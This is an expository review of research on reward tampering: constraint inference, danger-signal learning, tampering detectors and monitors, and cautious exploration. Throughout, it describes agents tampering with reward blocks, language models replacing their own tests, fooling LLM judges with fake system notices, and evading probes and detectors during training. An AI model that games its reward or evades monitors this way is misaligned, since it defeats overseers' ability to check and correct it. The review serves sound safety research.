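Inverse constrained reinforcement learning assumes that the experts in a set of demonstrations do a task well while obeying some unknown constraint, and looks for the constraint that best explains their behaviour. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual procedure as a loop. An algorithm trains an agent under the constraints found so far, forbids the places this agent goes but the experts don't, and repeats until the agent behaves like the experts.

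Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a calculation. They assume that an expert follows a course of action $\xi$ with probability

$$P(\xi \mid C) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\xi)}}{Z(C)}$$

if the constraint $C$ allows it, and never otherwise. $R(\xi)$ is its total reward, and $\beta$ measures how consistently the expert pursues reward. $Z(C)$ is the sum of $e^{\beta R}$ over everything $C$ allows. Forbidding more behaviour shrinks $Z(C)$, which makes the demonstrations more probable. The best constraint therefore removes as much probable behaviour as possible without ruling out any demonstration. An action is a good candidate if someone seeking reward would probably have taken it and the experts never did.

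In a test with 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle, the algorithm inferred the obstacle's presence from their paths. It missed some of the squares the obstacle covered and wrongly marked three others. In a simulated grid, it also failed to infer a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal lay to the right, so an agent would hardly ever have made that move even if it were allowed.

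Tampering has the same problem. Suppose a skilled worker steers the sorting robot by remote control, uses both routes and never covers the camera. Let $\beta = 3$. Scobee and Sastry add a constraint only if it improves the fit to the demonstrations by more than a threshold, which they set at 0.1 in their grid. Forbidding the robot to cover the camera improves the fit by the logarithm of the factor by which $Z$ shrinks, summed over the 20 steps of a shift.

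| What the worker is assumed to want | $Z$ per step, covering allowed | $Z$ per step, covering forbidden | Improvement per shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed reward | $e^{3} + e^{6} + e^{30}$ | $e^{3} + e^{6}$ | 479 |
| True reward | $e^{3} + e^{6} + e^{0}$ | $e^{3} + e^{6}$ | 0.05 |

A worker who wants the parcels sorted has no reason to cover the camera, so their never covering it is almost no evidence of a rule against it, and the algorithm adds no constraint. The designers could instead assume that the worker wanted the observed reward. The algorithm would then immediately forbid covering the camera, but it would also forbid every other high-scoring action the worker didn't take, including a legitimate shortcut they hadn't noticed.

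The worker may also have been unable to raise the arm, perhaps because the remote control had no command for it. The algorithm assumes the worker could have taken every action in its model, so it may infer a rule against raising the arm when the worker never had that choice.

Even without these problems, many constraints can explain the same demonstrations. If a constraint could forbid any set of actions, the one that best explains the demonstrations would forbid everything the experts didn't do. Designers usually avoid this by preferring the smallest constraint that explains the behaviour, but that constraint also doesn't forbid tampering that the experts had no reason to consider.

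The opposite choice, treating all unseen behaviour as unsafe, looks more promising here. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes a method by Lindner and colleagues that does this. The method represents each policy by its average features, such as the number of floor crossings, and allows only policies whose averages are a weighted mixture of those demonstrated. This requires no assumption about what the experts wanted. If no demonstration includes covering the camera, no mixture does either, so the method forbids it even if nobody thought of it, provided that "times the camera was covered" is one of the features. If the only feature is floor crossings, the method can't distinguish covering the camera all day from taking the long route. The agent also has little room to improve on the demonstrations, and may do very badly on a new task.

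Newer methods mostly address other difficulties. Many earlier methods let the agent explore while they infer the constraint, so the agent may violate it in the process. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) avoids this by learning a model of the dynamics from safe demonstrations. The algorithm uses the model to generate slightly different behaviour that would have earned more reward, and treats that behaviour as probably forbidden. In the main setting, it must still be given the reward the experts were pursuing. The model is also reliable only near the demonstrations, so it may predict poorly what happens when a robot reaches for a camera that no expert went near.

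An inferred ban, like a limit of zero, holds however much reward the forbidden action brings, while a learned penalty may be outweighed. In an example from the survey, experts avoid a path with a reward of 10 and take one with a reward of 9. A ban on the first path would explain this, but so would a penalty of 1.5. If the safe path's reward is only 8 in a new environment, an agent that learned the penalty takes the forbidden path for a net 8.5, while an agent that learned the ban still avoids it.

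The label comes from what the demonstrators don't do, so they don't have to recognise tampering. They also record their demonstrations before training begins, when the agent can't influence them. But the agent may still corrupt the information used to check whether its behaviour stays within the inferred limits.

### One bit of warning per step

A warning contains less information than a demonstration, but a language model may be able to work out the rule behind it. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) tests this with a method called EPO-Safe. The model's weights stay fixed, and it records everything it learns in a short list of rules.

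1. The model reads a description of a small world and its current rules, which at first say only to reach the target efficiently. It then plans a sequence of actions.
2. A simulator carries out the plan and reports the visible reward. A "danger oracle" marks each dangerous step, without explaining why it was dangerous.
3. After three episodes, the model reviews the results, guesses what caused the warnings and rewrites its rules.
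4. The process stops after three rounds.

The experiments used five worlds from the gridworld suite, each with a visible reward and a hidden score. The table gives Claude Sonnet 4.6's hidden scores in the last round, as medians over three runs.

| World and cause of a warning | Safe policy | Fixed prompt | Reviewing reward only | Reviewing reward and warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side Effects: pushing a box into a corner | 43 | 38 | 35 | 43 |
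| Off Switch: disabling the switch | 42 | 38 | 38 | 42 |
| Absent Supervisor: taking a forbidden shortcut | 41 | 17 | 17 | 25 |
| Boat Race: going the wrong way round | 20 | 20 | −10 | 20 |
| Whisky and Gold: taking an item that scrambles later actions | 44 | −4 | 44 | 44 |

With warnings, the model usually found the safe behaviour within one or two rounds. It wrote specific rules, for example that entering a box's cell is dangerous from the north but safe from the west. Gemini 3 Flash matched the safe policy in every world except Off Switch, where the warnings made no clear difference. Both models also avoided all warnings by the last round in five text versions of the worlds, such as one that involved migrating a database without destroying data.

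Gallego concludes that reviewing reward alone makes an agent less safe by encouraging reward hacking. Side Effects is better evidence of hacking than Boat Race. In Side Effects, the unsafe route earns 45 instead of 43, and the model wrote a rule against ever moving away from the goal, which ruled out the safe detour. In Boat Race, the model started with the safe policy and abandoned it within two rounds, but its visible reward also fell, from 10 to −5, so the unsafe behaviour did not earn it more reward. In Whisky and Gold, reward alone was enough for safe behaviour, because taking the item ruined the task.

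In the reward-only condition, every episode report included a statement that there had been no safety warnings, even when the oracle had detected danger. The model therefore lacked a safety signal and also received false reassurance. An agent that blocked its own oracle's warnings would be in the same position.

Gallego tested the opposite error by adding false alarms. When half of the safe steps triggered a warning, the hidden score fell by 15% on average. It did not fall in Off Switch or Whisky and Gold, but it fell by 59% in Absent Supervisor, from 41 to 17. The model earned the same 17 there with no warnings. Gallego did not test missed warnings or a manipulated oracle, and expects missed warnings to do more harm than false ones.

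The main limitation is that Gallego derives the oracle's warnings from the hidden true objective. In Side Effects and Absent Supervisor, for example, the oracle gives a warning whenever the true reward of a step is lower than the visible one. Such an oracle would detect any tampering that inflates the visible reward, because it has access to the true reward, which the designers of a real system lack. The oracle also runs outside the simulated world, so the agent can't influence it.

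Gallego replies that flagging a dangerous step is easier than writing a rule. A reviewer may see that pushing a box caused harm without being able to explain which pushes are safe. This is a good answer when the reviewer can see the harm, but a reviewer who sees only the sorting robot's count of ten parcels has no reason to flag anything. None of the five worlds tests this case, because none lets the agent corrupt its observed reward.

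### Predicting which loophole comes first

A language model can also guess the constraints before anything has gone wrong. In *LCO* (2026), Wan, Chen and colleagues asked models to write three to five safety rules for each task before acting, and then to search for a response that satisfied them. On tasks with simulated tools, the share of runs in which GPT-4 behaved unsafely fell from 22% to 7%. The agent's own model writes the rules, and GPT-4 also judged the outcomes, so the rules and the evaluation could both miss a danger that GPT-4 doesn't recognise.

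In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) instead base their predictions on measurements. They trained a small language model to solve maths problems, while a second language model judged whether each answer earned a reward. Language-model judges sometimes accept nonsense, such as a lone opening bracket or the words "Thought process:". Some of the tricks that fool them, such as a fake system notice with an instruction to approve the answer, come close to observation tampering.

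A trick can spread only if the model tries it and the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiply the two rates to get what they call the exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat p \times \text{FPR}.$$

$N$ is the number of responses per training step (256 in the experiments), $\hat p$ is the share of the untrained model's responses that use the trick, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate, the share of problems on which it accepts the trick. One judge accepted the lone bracket on 63% of problems. If a model produces it in 4% of its responses, the exposure is $256 \times 0.04 \times 0.63 \approx 6.5$ rewarded brackets per step.

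The small model produced such tricks naturally only 19 times in 174,760 responses. Lyu and colleagues therefore added 14 known tricks to its fine-tuning data in different amounts and did 36 training runs with seven judges. The model came to exploit a trick in 12 of these runs. The first trick it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest false-positive rate in only six. Exposure also predicted the correct trick in all six later runs with only two tricks in the data, where one of the two rates alone would have predicted the wrong one.

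Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. The training algorithm compares each response with seven others to the same problem, so an accepted trick counts for more when most honest attempts fail. It carried about 2.6 times as much weight in training on hard problems as on easy ones.

Designers could turn such predictions into constraints by forbidding the most likely trick. Lyu and colleagues blocked one trick by rule in each of four runs, and exposure correctly predicted the first exploited trick in three of them. In the two runs where they blocked the trick that the model had exploited before, the model switched to another, with a delay of only 10 and 20 training steps out of 300. Forbidding the most likely trick therefore gained little time. Exposure also doesn't predict whether a trick that the judge accepts more readily will replace the first one later in a run.

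The labels come from the researchers, who chose the 14 tricks and knew that a bracket is never a correct answer. To measure exploitation during training, they used a separate program that compares the final answer with a reference. The model never sees the program's result and gets no reward from it, so it has neither the means nor an incentive to fool the program. This works for maths problems with whole-number answers, but the designers of the sorting robot have no reference count of parcels.

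They could still estimate an exposure for covering the camera by counting how often an untrained robot does it and how often the program misreads the dark image, but they would first have to think of that trick. For a trick that the untrained robot never tries, such as placing a tall parcel in front of the lens, the estimate would be close to zero, even if the robot discovered it halfway through training.

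## What happens when tampering is detected and penalised during training?

Designers who have already seen an agent tamper can train a detector on recorded examples and subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the detector flags tampering. DeepMind researchers tried this in 2020 and found that the agent learned to tamper in ways the detector missed. Later experiments with language models had more success, but the models often learned to evade detection too.

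### A reward made of blocks

REALab, the platform that Kumar and colleagues built without the secure feedback assumption, stores the reward in the positions of two blocks in the agent's simulated 3D room rather than in a separate reward channel. To record a reward, the simulator places the offset block at the corresponding distance from the base block's *original* position. The agent then receives the *current* distance between the two blocks as its reward.

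Suppose the base block starts at position 0 and the agent earns a reward of 1, so the simulator puts the offset block at 1. If the agent pushes the offset block to 6, it observes a reward of 6, but the simulator corrects this at the next step. If it instead pushes the base block to −5, the simulator keeps placing the offset block relative to 0, and every later observed reward is 5 too high.

The simulator also tracks the true reward, so researchers can measure how well an agent did its task. Kumar and colleagues intended REALab as a unit test, a quick check that developers can run on an agent design before using it where tampering is possible.

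### The detector experiment

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) used REALab for a task with apples. Small apples are worth 1 each, and a large one behind a locked door is worth 10 but ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small apples first. An episode counted as tampering if the reward the agent read from the blocks ever differed by more than 10 from the reward the simulator had written.

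They recorded episodes from ordinary agents, which usually tampered, and from agents that received the true reward directly. They used these labelled recordings to train a neural network to estimate the probability that an agent was tampering. A new agent then learned the task with a penalty proportional to this probability, and its episode ended if the probability exceeded 0.5. Ending the episode mattered because the penalty reached the agent through the same blocks, so an agent that kept tampering could have overwritten it.

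The detector had looked excellent beforehand. On an ordinary agent whose episodes it had not seen, it fired in 98% of all episodes and missed none of those with tampering. These were the results after training:

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|
| Reward from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Reward from the blocks, with detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Secure reward | 6% | 14.8 |
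| Secure reward, with detector | 2% | 14.4 |

The rise from 78% to 84% means little, because the figures are averages over two training runs and the tampering rate of ordinary agents varied by 20% across three runs. For the other agents it varied by less than 3%, and returns varied by less than 1. But the detector clearly failed to prevent tampering. In 46% of episodes, more than half of those with tampering, the agent tampered without triggering the cut-off. It had learned to move the blocks more gradually than the agents in the recordings.

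The detector's earlier accuracy didn't carry over because it was measured on ordinary agents, whose reward didn't depend on avoiding detection. Once the detector affected the reward, training favoured whatever tampering it missed. The incentive to tamper was also large, since ordinary agents observed returns roughly 300 times those of agents with a secure reward. If detected episodes earned zero reward, tampering would still raise the expected observed return unless the detector stopped more than about 299 in 300 attempts.

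An agent with a secure reward gained nothing from moving the blocks, so it disturbed them only by accident. The penalty made these accidents rarer, and the agent had no incentive to look for gaps in the detector. Uesato and colleagues concluded that designers should combine detection with a method that removes the incentive to tamper, such as decoupled approval, which they tested in the same paper.

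### Language models that replace their own tests

Researchers have run similar experiments on language models that learn to program by reinforcement learning. In *Steering RL Training*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems. An answer earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for correct formatting. A deliberate flaw in the set-up also allowed an answer to replace the function that ran the tests, which is reward function tampering. Before this training, the model did this or tried to in 0.09% of answers. After 200 training steps, 79% of its answers failed the real tests and passed only the replacement.

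The researchers compared two ways of using a monitor that flags such answers. Penalising subtracts 3 points from a flagged answer, so training pushes the model away from it. Discarding removes the answer from training, so the model learns nothing from it. They ran each combination of monitor and method three times.

With a perfect monitor, penalties reduced tampering to about 0% and discarding reduced it to 0.9%, and the model solved more problems than one trained without the flaw. The remaining 0.9% is surprising because no successful tampering contributed to training. However, the monitor did allow answers that replaced the tests without benefiting from it, and such answers kept becoming more common.

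With weaker monitors, tampering exceeded 20% in four of the runs that discarded flagged answers and in only one that penalised them. But at the same monitor accuracy, the model solved about 2.3 percentage points more problems with discarding. Discarding a good answer by mistake only wastes that answer and doesn't discourage good code, as a mistaken penalty does. If a monitor discards too much, however, the few tampering answers that get through can dominate the rest of the batch. This happened in one run where the monitor flagged more than half of the answers.

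### How large the penalty has to be

The one penalty run that broke out used a monitor with 90% accuracy. A tampering answer earned 0.5 points if the monitor caught it and 3.5 if not, so the average was

$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.8.$$

An honest answer that failed the tests earned only 0.5. On problems that the model couldn't solve, tampering therefore still paid.

The same reasoning gives a general condition. Let $R$ be the reward for passing the tests, $P$ the penalty, and $s$ the chance that an honest attempt succeeds. Let $\rho$ be the share of tampering answers that the monitor flags and $\varphi$ the share of honest answers that it flags by mistake. Tampering pays less than honest work if

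$$(\rho - \varphi)\,P > (1 - s)\,R.$$

If the penalty equals the reward ($P = R$), a monitor that is right 90% of the time on both tampering and honest attempts gives $\rho - \varphi = 0.8$. This is enough only if honest attempts succeed more than 20% of the time. Designers can improve the monitor, raise the penalty or choose easier problems.

Tampering is less likely to take over when the training problems are easier. In a later study, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), tampering took over in every unmonitored run on hard problems, which the untrained model solved about 20% of the time. On easier problems, which the untrained model solved 49% of the time, tampering took over in 60% of unmonitored runs and began about 70 steps later on average.

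*From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) shows the effect of scarce rewards for honest attempts within single training runs. The models tried to replace the tests from the start, but their own solutions failed the replacements they wrote. They went back to honest attempts for a while, rarely succeeded, and then resumed tampering, this time writing tests that accepted anything. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct answers could contribute to each update, the honest phase became shorter. A run that looks honest after 20 steps may therefore return to tampering later.

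### Accuracy before training and during it

The condition above treats $\rho$ as fixed, but training can lower it. In 2026, Wong and colleagues studied this with ten runs per set-up, twice as many training steps and two realistic monitors. One was a probe, a small classifier applied to the model's internal activations and trained on examples of deception from other tasks. The other was a larger language model used as a judge and given a general description of reward hacking that didn't mention the flaw. Tampering still became dominant in most runs with penalties from either monitor, and the final models solved fewer problems than a model trained without the flaw.

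To find out whether the monitors were too inaccurate, Wong and colleagues simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the correct labels. Simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy matched or outperformed real ones that had been at least as accurate before training. A real monitor repeats the same mistakes, which gives the model a pattern to learn that random errors don't. Among several judges with similar accuracy before training, the more capable ones lost less accuracy during training.

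The model came to evade the probe in two stages. It first produced tampering answers that the probe had misclassified all along. Later, the model's internal activations shifted, so the probe gave lower scores to answers it would have flagged in the original model. This happened even though the model received only a penalty and no direct information about how the probe worked.

This seems to contradict the 2025 comparison, in which penalties from a probe eliminated tampering in all three runs, but that probe had learned from examples of the same kind of tampering on similar problems. When Wong and colleagues trained such a probe in 2026, using three earlier training runs, it also suppressed tampering. The activations did not shift when they repeated those runs with the probe in place. In seven runs with the data in a new order, however, the activations shifted about as much as they had with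 the general probe. The monitor can therefore become less reliable even while the tampering rate stays low.

Light or infrequent penalties didn't stop tampering and created little pressure to evade them. Stronger penalties suppressed tampering more often but caused larger shifts in the activations. When the penalty was proportional to the probe's score and had twice the usual weight, the model ended up giving only wrong answers in 40% of runs.

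Discarding flagged answers completely prevented the shift in activations, plausibly because a discarded answer does not push the model away from the patterns that the probe recognises. Tampering still occurred, because the model could learn from tampering answers that the probe had always missed. Discarding answers flagged by the judge brought no benefit. Ending the episode, as in REALab, has no real equivalent in these experiments, because the answer is already complete when the monitor examines it.

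Wong and colleagues then combined easier problems, a more sensitive threshold, and either a stronger judge or discarding with the probe. They tested this combination on two other tasks. In medical chats, where the model could earn partial credit by agreeing with a patient's wrong guess, the improved probe and judge each reduced such answers by more than 22 percentage points compared with no monitor, to the level of a model trained without the flawed reward. Medical accuracy fell by 1.2 points with the probe but didn't fall with the judge. In short biographies, where the reward put too much weight on detail, the judge eliminated the excess of invented facts, but the probe hardly helped.

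These results are encouraging, but both tasks involve gaming a badly designed reward. Wong and colleagues tested the improvements separately on the programming task, where the model tampers, but didn't report testing the full combination there. All their experiments used one small model and flaws they knew about.

### Penalising a direction inside the model

Wu and Tang tried to avoid the need for examples of tampering. They wrote pairs of sentences on subjects other than programming, in which one sentence describes an illegitimate shortcut and the other an honest approach. The average difference between the model's activations for the two gives a "shortcut direction". During training, each answer gets a score for how far its activations point that way. The algorithm compares this score with those of other answers to the same problem and converts the difference into a standardised score $z$.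 If $z$ is above zero, the reward $r$ becomes

$$r' = r\,\big(1 - \alpha\,\sigma(z)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Wu and Tang used $\alpha = 2$. Because $\sigma(z)$ is at least one half when $z$ is positive, an answer just above the average loses its whole reward, and one further above it gets a negative reward. For example, a successful tampering answer with $r = 3.5$ and $z = 1$ ends up with a reward of about −1.6.

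They compared this method with a penalty from a language-model judge and with removing the shortcut direction from the activations while the model wrote its answers. Each cell in the table gives the share of answers in which the model tampered when it could change the tests, followed by the share of problems it solved when it couldn't.

| Training | Phi-4-mini | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 99.9%, 1.2% | 78.9%, 1.9% |
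| Direction removed while writing | 72.3%, 6.1% | 53.4%, 3.0% |
| Penalty from a judge | 31.6%, 8.1% | 23.6%, 4.3% |
| Reward reduced by shortcut score | 24.9%, 12.0% | 15.1%, 5.1% |
| No access to the tests in training | 2.5%, 15.2% | 1.9%, 6.8% |

The shortcut score reduced tampering the most and preserved more programming ability than the other interventions. On two Qwen3 models, it cut tampering from 75–79% to 16–18%. It also did little harm when Phi-4-mini had no access to the tests in training, and so there was no tampering to prevent. The model solved 15.0% of problems with the method and 15.2% without it.

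However, the model still tampered far more with this method than when it was trained without access to the tests. Wu and Tang acknowledge that restricting a model's permissions is generally simpler than intervening in its activations. They designed the experiment to make tampering easy to study, not to copy a typical production system.

The method also relies on some prior knowledge, because some of the sentence pairs describe exploiting a metric or an evaluator. Wu and Tang found that the shortcut direction hardly changed during training in models trained without the shortcut penalty, whether or not they had access to the tests. The direction might be less stable when the penalty is applied, because the shifts that Wong and colleagues observed occurred when a probe's score affected the reward.

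### Which forms of tampering survive

A penalty has to outweigh the gain from every form of tampering the agent can find. Suppose the sorting robot's designers train a detector on recordings of its hand covering the camera. The detector flags 95% of these attempts and 2% of honest steps, and each flag subtracts 20 points from the reward. Covering the lens by hand earns $10 - 0.95 \times 20 = -9$ per step on average. Crossing the wet floor earns $2 - 0.02 \times 20 = 1.6$, leaving aside its separate cost, so the penalty removes the incentive to use the hand.

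Suppose the robot instead blocks the view with a tall parcel, and the detector flags only 10% of these steps. The parcel trick earns $10 - 0.10 \times 20 = 8$, and training will favour it if the robot ever tries it. The designers would have to raise the penalty above 100 to make the trick less rewarding than crossing. At that level, false alarms cancel out everything the robot earns from an average crossing. If the detector flagged the trick in only 2% of steps, the same rate as honest work, no penalty would be large enough. If it flagged the trick even less often, raising the penalty would make the trick more attractive compared with honest work.

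A penalty can reduce tampering if the detector flags every profitable form of it much more often than it flags honest behaviour, and continues to do so as the agent changes. A penalty can also reduce accidents, as it did for the REALab agent with a secure reward. If the detector misses a profitable form of tampering, the penalty makes the detected forms less rewarding and leaves the missed one as the agent's best option.

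Uesato and colleagues suggest also using a detector to decide whether to deploy a finished agent. Designers could keep this detector out of training, so that the agent never gets a reward for fooling it. But a separate detector may share weaknesses with the one used in training. In three of the runs by Wong and colleagues, the accuracy of the judge that supplied the penalty fell by 43%, and that of three other judges not used in training fell by 30 to 34%. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, warn that when developers update the evaluator along with the model, the two may converge on shared blind spots instead of eliminating them.

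## Can cautious exploration keep an agent from tampering without any labels?

Designers who can't list every form of tampering could restrict exploration by a general principle that doesn't require them to describe tampering at all. They might let the agent do only what it can undo, have it treat anything new as dangerous, or keep it close to a policy that people already trust.

### Going only where there is a way back

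Most exploration algorithms assume that some policy leads from any state to any other, so the agent can recover from every mistake. A crashed helicopter is an obvious counterexample. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, dropped this assumption and required the agent to preserve its ability to return. An exploration policy $\pi_o$ is $\delta$-safe if there is a return policy $\pi_r$ for which

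$$\Pr\big(\text{reach } s_0 \;\big|\; \text{follow } \pi_o \text{ until time } T,\text{ then } \pi_r\big) \ge \delta.$$

Here $s_0$ is the home state and $T$ is the moment, unknown in advance, when someone recalls the agent. The probability covers both chance and the agent's uncertainty about how the world works, so it isn't enough that a way back certainly exists if the agent doesn't know which way it is.

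Deciding whether any $\delta$-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. Moldovan and Abbeel instead enforce a stricter condition that is quick to check. They tested this approach on a simulated rover exploring a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, using real terrain data. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees. The table shows how much the rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain in 15,000 steps, measured as a fall in entropy.

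| Required chance of return | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|
| None | 3,214 |
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |

Without the constraint, the rover soon got stuck in a crater, so here caution improved exploration.

One objection is that some good actions are irreversible. A one-way descent into a crater might be worth more to scientists than a year on its rim. Similarly, if the home state includes the position of every parcel and the sorting robot can't retrieve parcels from the bin, it can't return to that state after sorting even one. The designers would have to leave parcel positions out of the home state and require only that the robot can get back to its dock with all the equipment intact.

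Covering the camera then passes the test, just as it would pass a filter that only checks for a backup plan. The robot can always withdraw its hand and drive home, so the condition lets it cover the lens on all 20 steps of a shift. False parcels stay in the count, but so do real ones, so including the count in the home state would forbid sorting too. The condition does rule out smashing the camera, but it requires only that the agent be able to return. An agent that has replaced its reward function may be able to reinstall the old one but have no incentive to do so.

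### Why an agent with an optimality guarantee tries everything

Caution also conflicts with a guarantee that theorists have wanted for learning agents. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment $\nu$,

$$V^*_\nu(h_t) - V^\pi_\nu(h_t) \to 0$$

with probability 1. Here $h_t$ is the history so far, $V^\pi_\nu$ is the agent's expected future reward, and $V^*_\nu$ is the best achievable from the same position. This looks like a modest demand, since an agent that has fallen into a trap meets it by doing as well as anyone could inside the trap.

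Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that asymptotic optimality is dangerous. Suppose the agent tries some course of action $n$ times and then never again. Some computable world matches everything the agent has observed, but in that world attempt $n+1$ brings the maximum reward forever. To be optimal there too, the agent has to try once more. The same argument applies after every attempt, so the agent must keep trying for as long as opportunities recur.

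Any event therefore either happens eventually or becomes permanently impossible for the agent to bring about. Since the agent's own destruction is one such event, the agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated. Similarly, the robot eventually covers the camera unless it loses the ability to.

The proof assumes that nothing in the true world gives near-maximal reward forever. Tampering could well break that assumption, because the sorting robot observes the highest reward for as long as it keeps the lens covered. But then the agent must tamper to meet the optimality requirement, since no policy that avoids tampering earns nearly as much.

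The result applies only to agents with the guarantee, which most practical algorithms lack. Even AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises expected reward over all computable worlds, may stop exploring once it expects to lose more reward by exploring than it would gain. Designers should therefore ask for a weaker guarantee.

Cohen and colleagues proposed an agent called Mentee, which hands control to a mentor when it expects to learn a lot from watching. They proved that its reward eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's and that it defers less and less. In a 10-by-10 grid with traps, Mentee deferred on about 7% of steps. It outperformed the mentor, who avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random, and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps.

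However, Mentee is safe only when it explores. The rest of the time, it does whatever has the highest expected reward. If it worked out that a dark image counts as ten parcels, it would cover the lens without needing to explore.

### Assuming the worst about anything new

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) extends this caution to every action the agent chooses for itself.

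1. It gives a weight to each of many models of the world and updates the weights by Bayes' rule as it observes more.
2. It takes the models with the most weight until together they hold more than a fraction $\beta$ of the total.
3. It looks for the policy with the highest expected reward in the *worst* of these models.
4. It draws one model of the world and one of the mentor at random, according to their weights. If the mentor would do better there by a random margin, or if the worst-case reward is 0, the mentor acts instead.

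Let $E$ be an event that has never happened. Cohen and Hutter proved that

$$\Pr(\text{the agent never causes } E \text{ for the first time}) \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}.$$

The model $\mu_E$ is identical to the true world until $E$ happens, and gives zero reward from then on. The agent initially assigns it weight $w(\mu_E)$. Until $E$ happens, no observation can distinguish $\mu_E$ from the true world. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, $\mu_E$ stays among the models the agent considers, so causing $E$ has a worst-case reward of 0, and the agent does something else or defers.

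The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The true world is among the agent's models, which include every model up to some level of computational complexity.
- A program of similarly limited complexity can tell from the history of actions, observations and rewards whether $E$ has happened.
- Real rewards never fall below some fixed positive number, and the mentor's policy is among the agent's models of the mentor.

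Nobody has to describe $E$ to the agent, or even think of it. The theorem therefore covers tampering that the mentor never performs, if that tampering meets the second assumption. If nobody has ever covered the camera or blocked its view with a tall parcel, a sufficiently pessimistic robot probably won't be the first to do either. As $\beta$ approaches 1, the probability that the agent ever takes an action the mentor would never take goes to 0. The agent can still do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between two actions, one of which gives twice the reward, and the agent learns to choose the better one more than half the time.

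In principle, this is what the designers wanted, but it has serious drawbacks. If $w(\mu_E)$ is one in a million, a 95% guarantee needs $\beta = 0.99999995$. More complicated events generally start with less weight, so a single $\beta$ doesn't protect equally well against all of them. The agent also avoids harmless new actions, such as taking a shortcut nobody has used.

The protection against an event ends the first time it happens, whoever causes it. Once the mentor has wiped the lens with a cloth, "the lens is covered" has a precedent, though the more complicated event "the lens is covered for a whole minute" still has none. The agent can run only with very simple sets of models, and Cohen and Hutter offer it as an ideal for practical methods to approximate.

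Cohen and Hutter also sketch an informal argument about tampering that doesn't depend on precedent. Suppose operators type the agent's reward on a keyboard. One model equates the reward with the typed number, another with how satisfied the operators are, and both fit the data so far. An ordinary Bayesian agent would benefit from seizing the keyboard to find out which model is right. A pessimistic agent that considers both models goes by the lower prediction, so it expects little reward from seizing the keyboard, which would not satisfy the operators. The theorem by Everitt and colleagues that rewards alone can't reveal which of two such worlds is real still holds, but the agent avoids actions whose value depends on the answer. Cohen and Hutter say that their argument is not conclusive, and that reassuring arguments deserve more suspicion than worrying ones.

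### Staying close to a trusted policy

Developers of language models use a much cheaper form of caution. They start from a reference policy and penalise the trained model for moving away from it. The usual penalty is the KL divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the new probabilities and the old ones. As *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives, the best policy under such a penalty is

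$$\pi(a) \;\propto\; \pi_0(a)\, e^{R(a)/\eta},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the reference policy, $R$ is the reward and $\eta$ is the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the sorting robot's reference policy takes the long route on 70% of steps, crosses the wet floor on 30% and covers the camera once in a million steps. Ignoring the cost of crossings, the best policy covers the camera on 0.5% of steps if $\eta = 1$, but on 96% if $\eta = 0.5$. If the reference policy never covers the camera, the best policy never does either, for any $\eta$ above zero. This protection needs no labels, but it depends heavily on whether the reference policy's probability of covering the camera is exactly zero or only very small.

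Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue for a different penalty. They assume that observed and true reward have a positive correlation $r$ under the reference policy, and say that hacking occurs if an agent trained on the observed reward earns less true reward than the reference policy. For any policy $\pi$ that does only things the reference policy sometimes does, they proved

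$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \;\ge\; \frac1r\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{obs}}}{\sigma_{\text{obs}}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

Each $\Delta$ is a reward's improvement over the reference policy, and each $\sigma$ is that reward's standard deviation under the reference policy. $\chi^2$ (chi-squared) measures how much the new policy's visits to states and actions differ from the reference policy's. If the right-hand side is positive, the true reward must have improved.

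Comparing visits matters because a small change in behaviour can lead to very different states. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time took actions close to the reference policy's but drove patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. Similarly, a single command that replaces the reward function changes the agent's actions only slightly but greatly affects every later state.

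Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty on a version of the tomato world in which standing in a sprinkler makes every plant look watered. These are the true rewards:

| Policy | True reward |
|---|---|
| Reference policy | 5.86 |
| Trained on observed reward, no penalty | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on action probabilities | 6.33 |
| $\chi^2$ penalty on visited states and actions | 9.17 |
| Trained on true reward | 8.54 |

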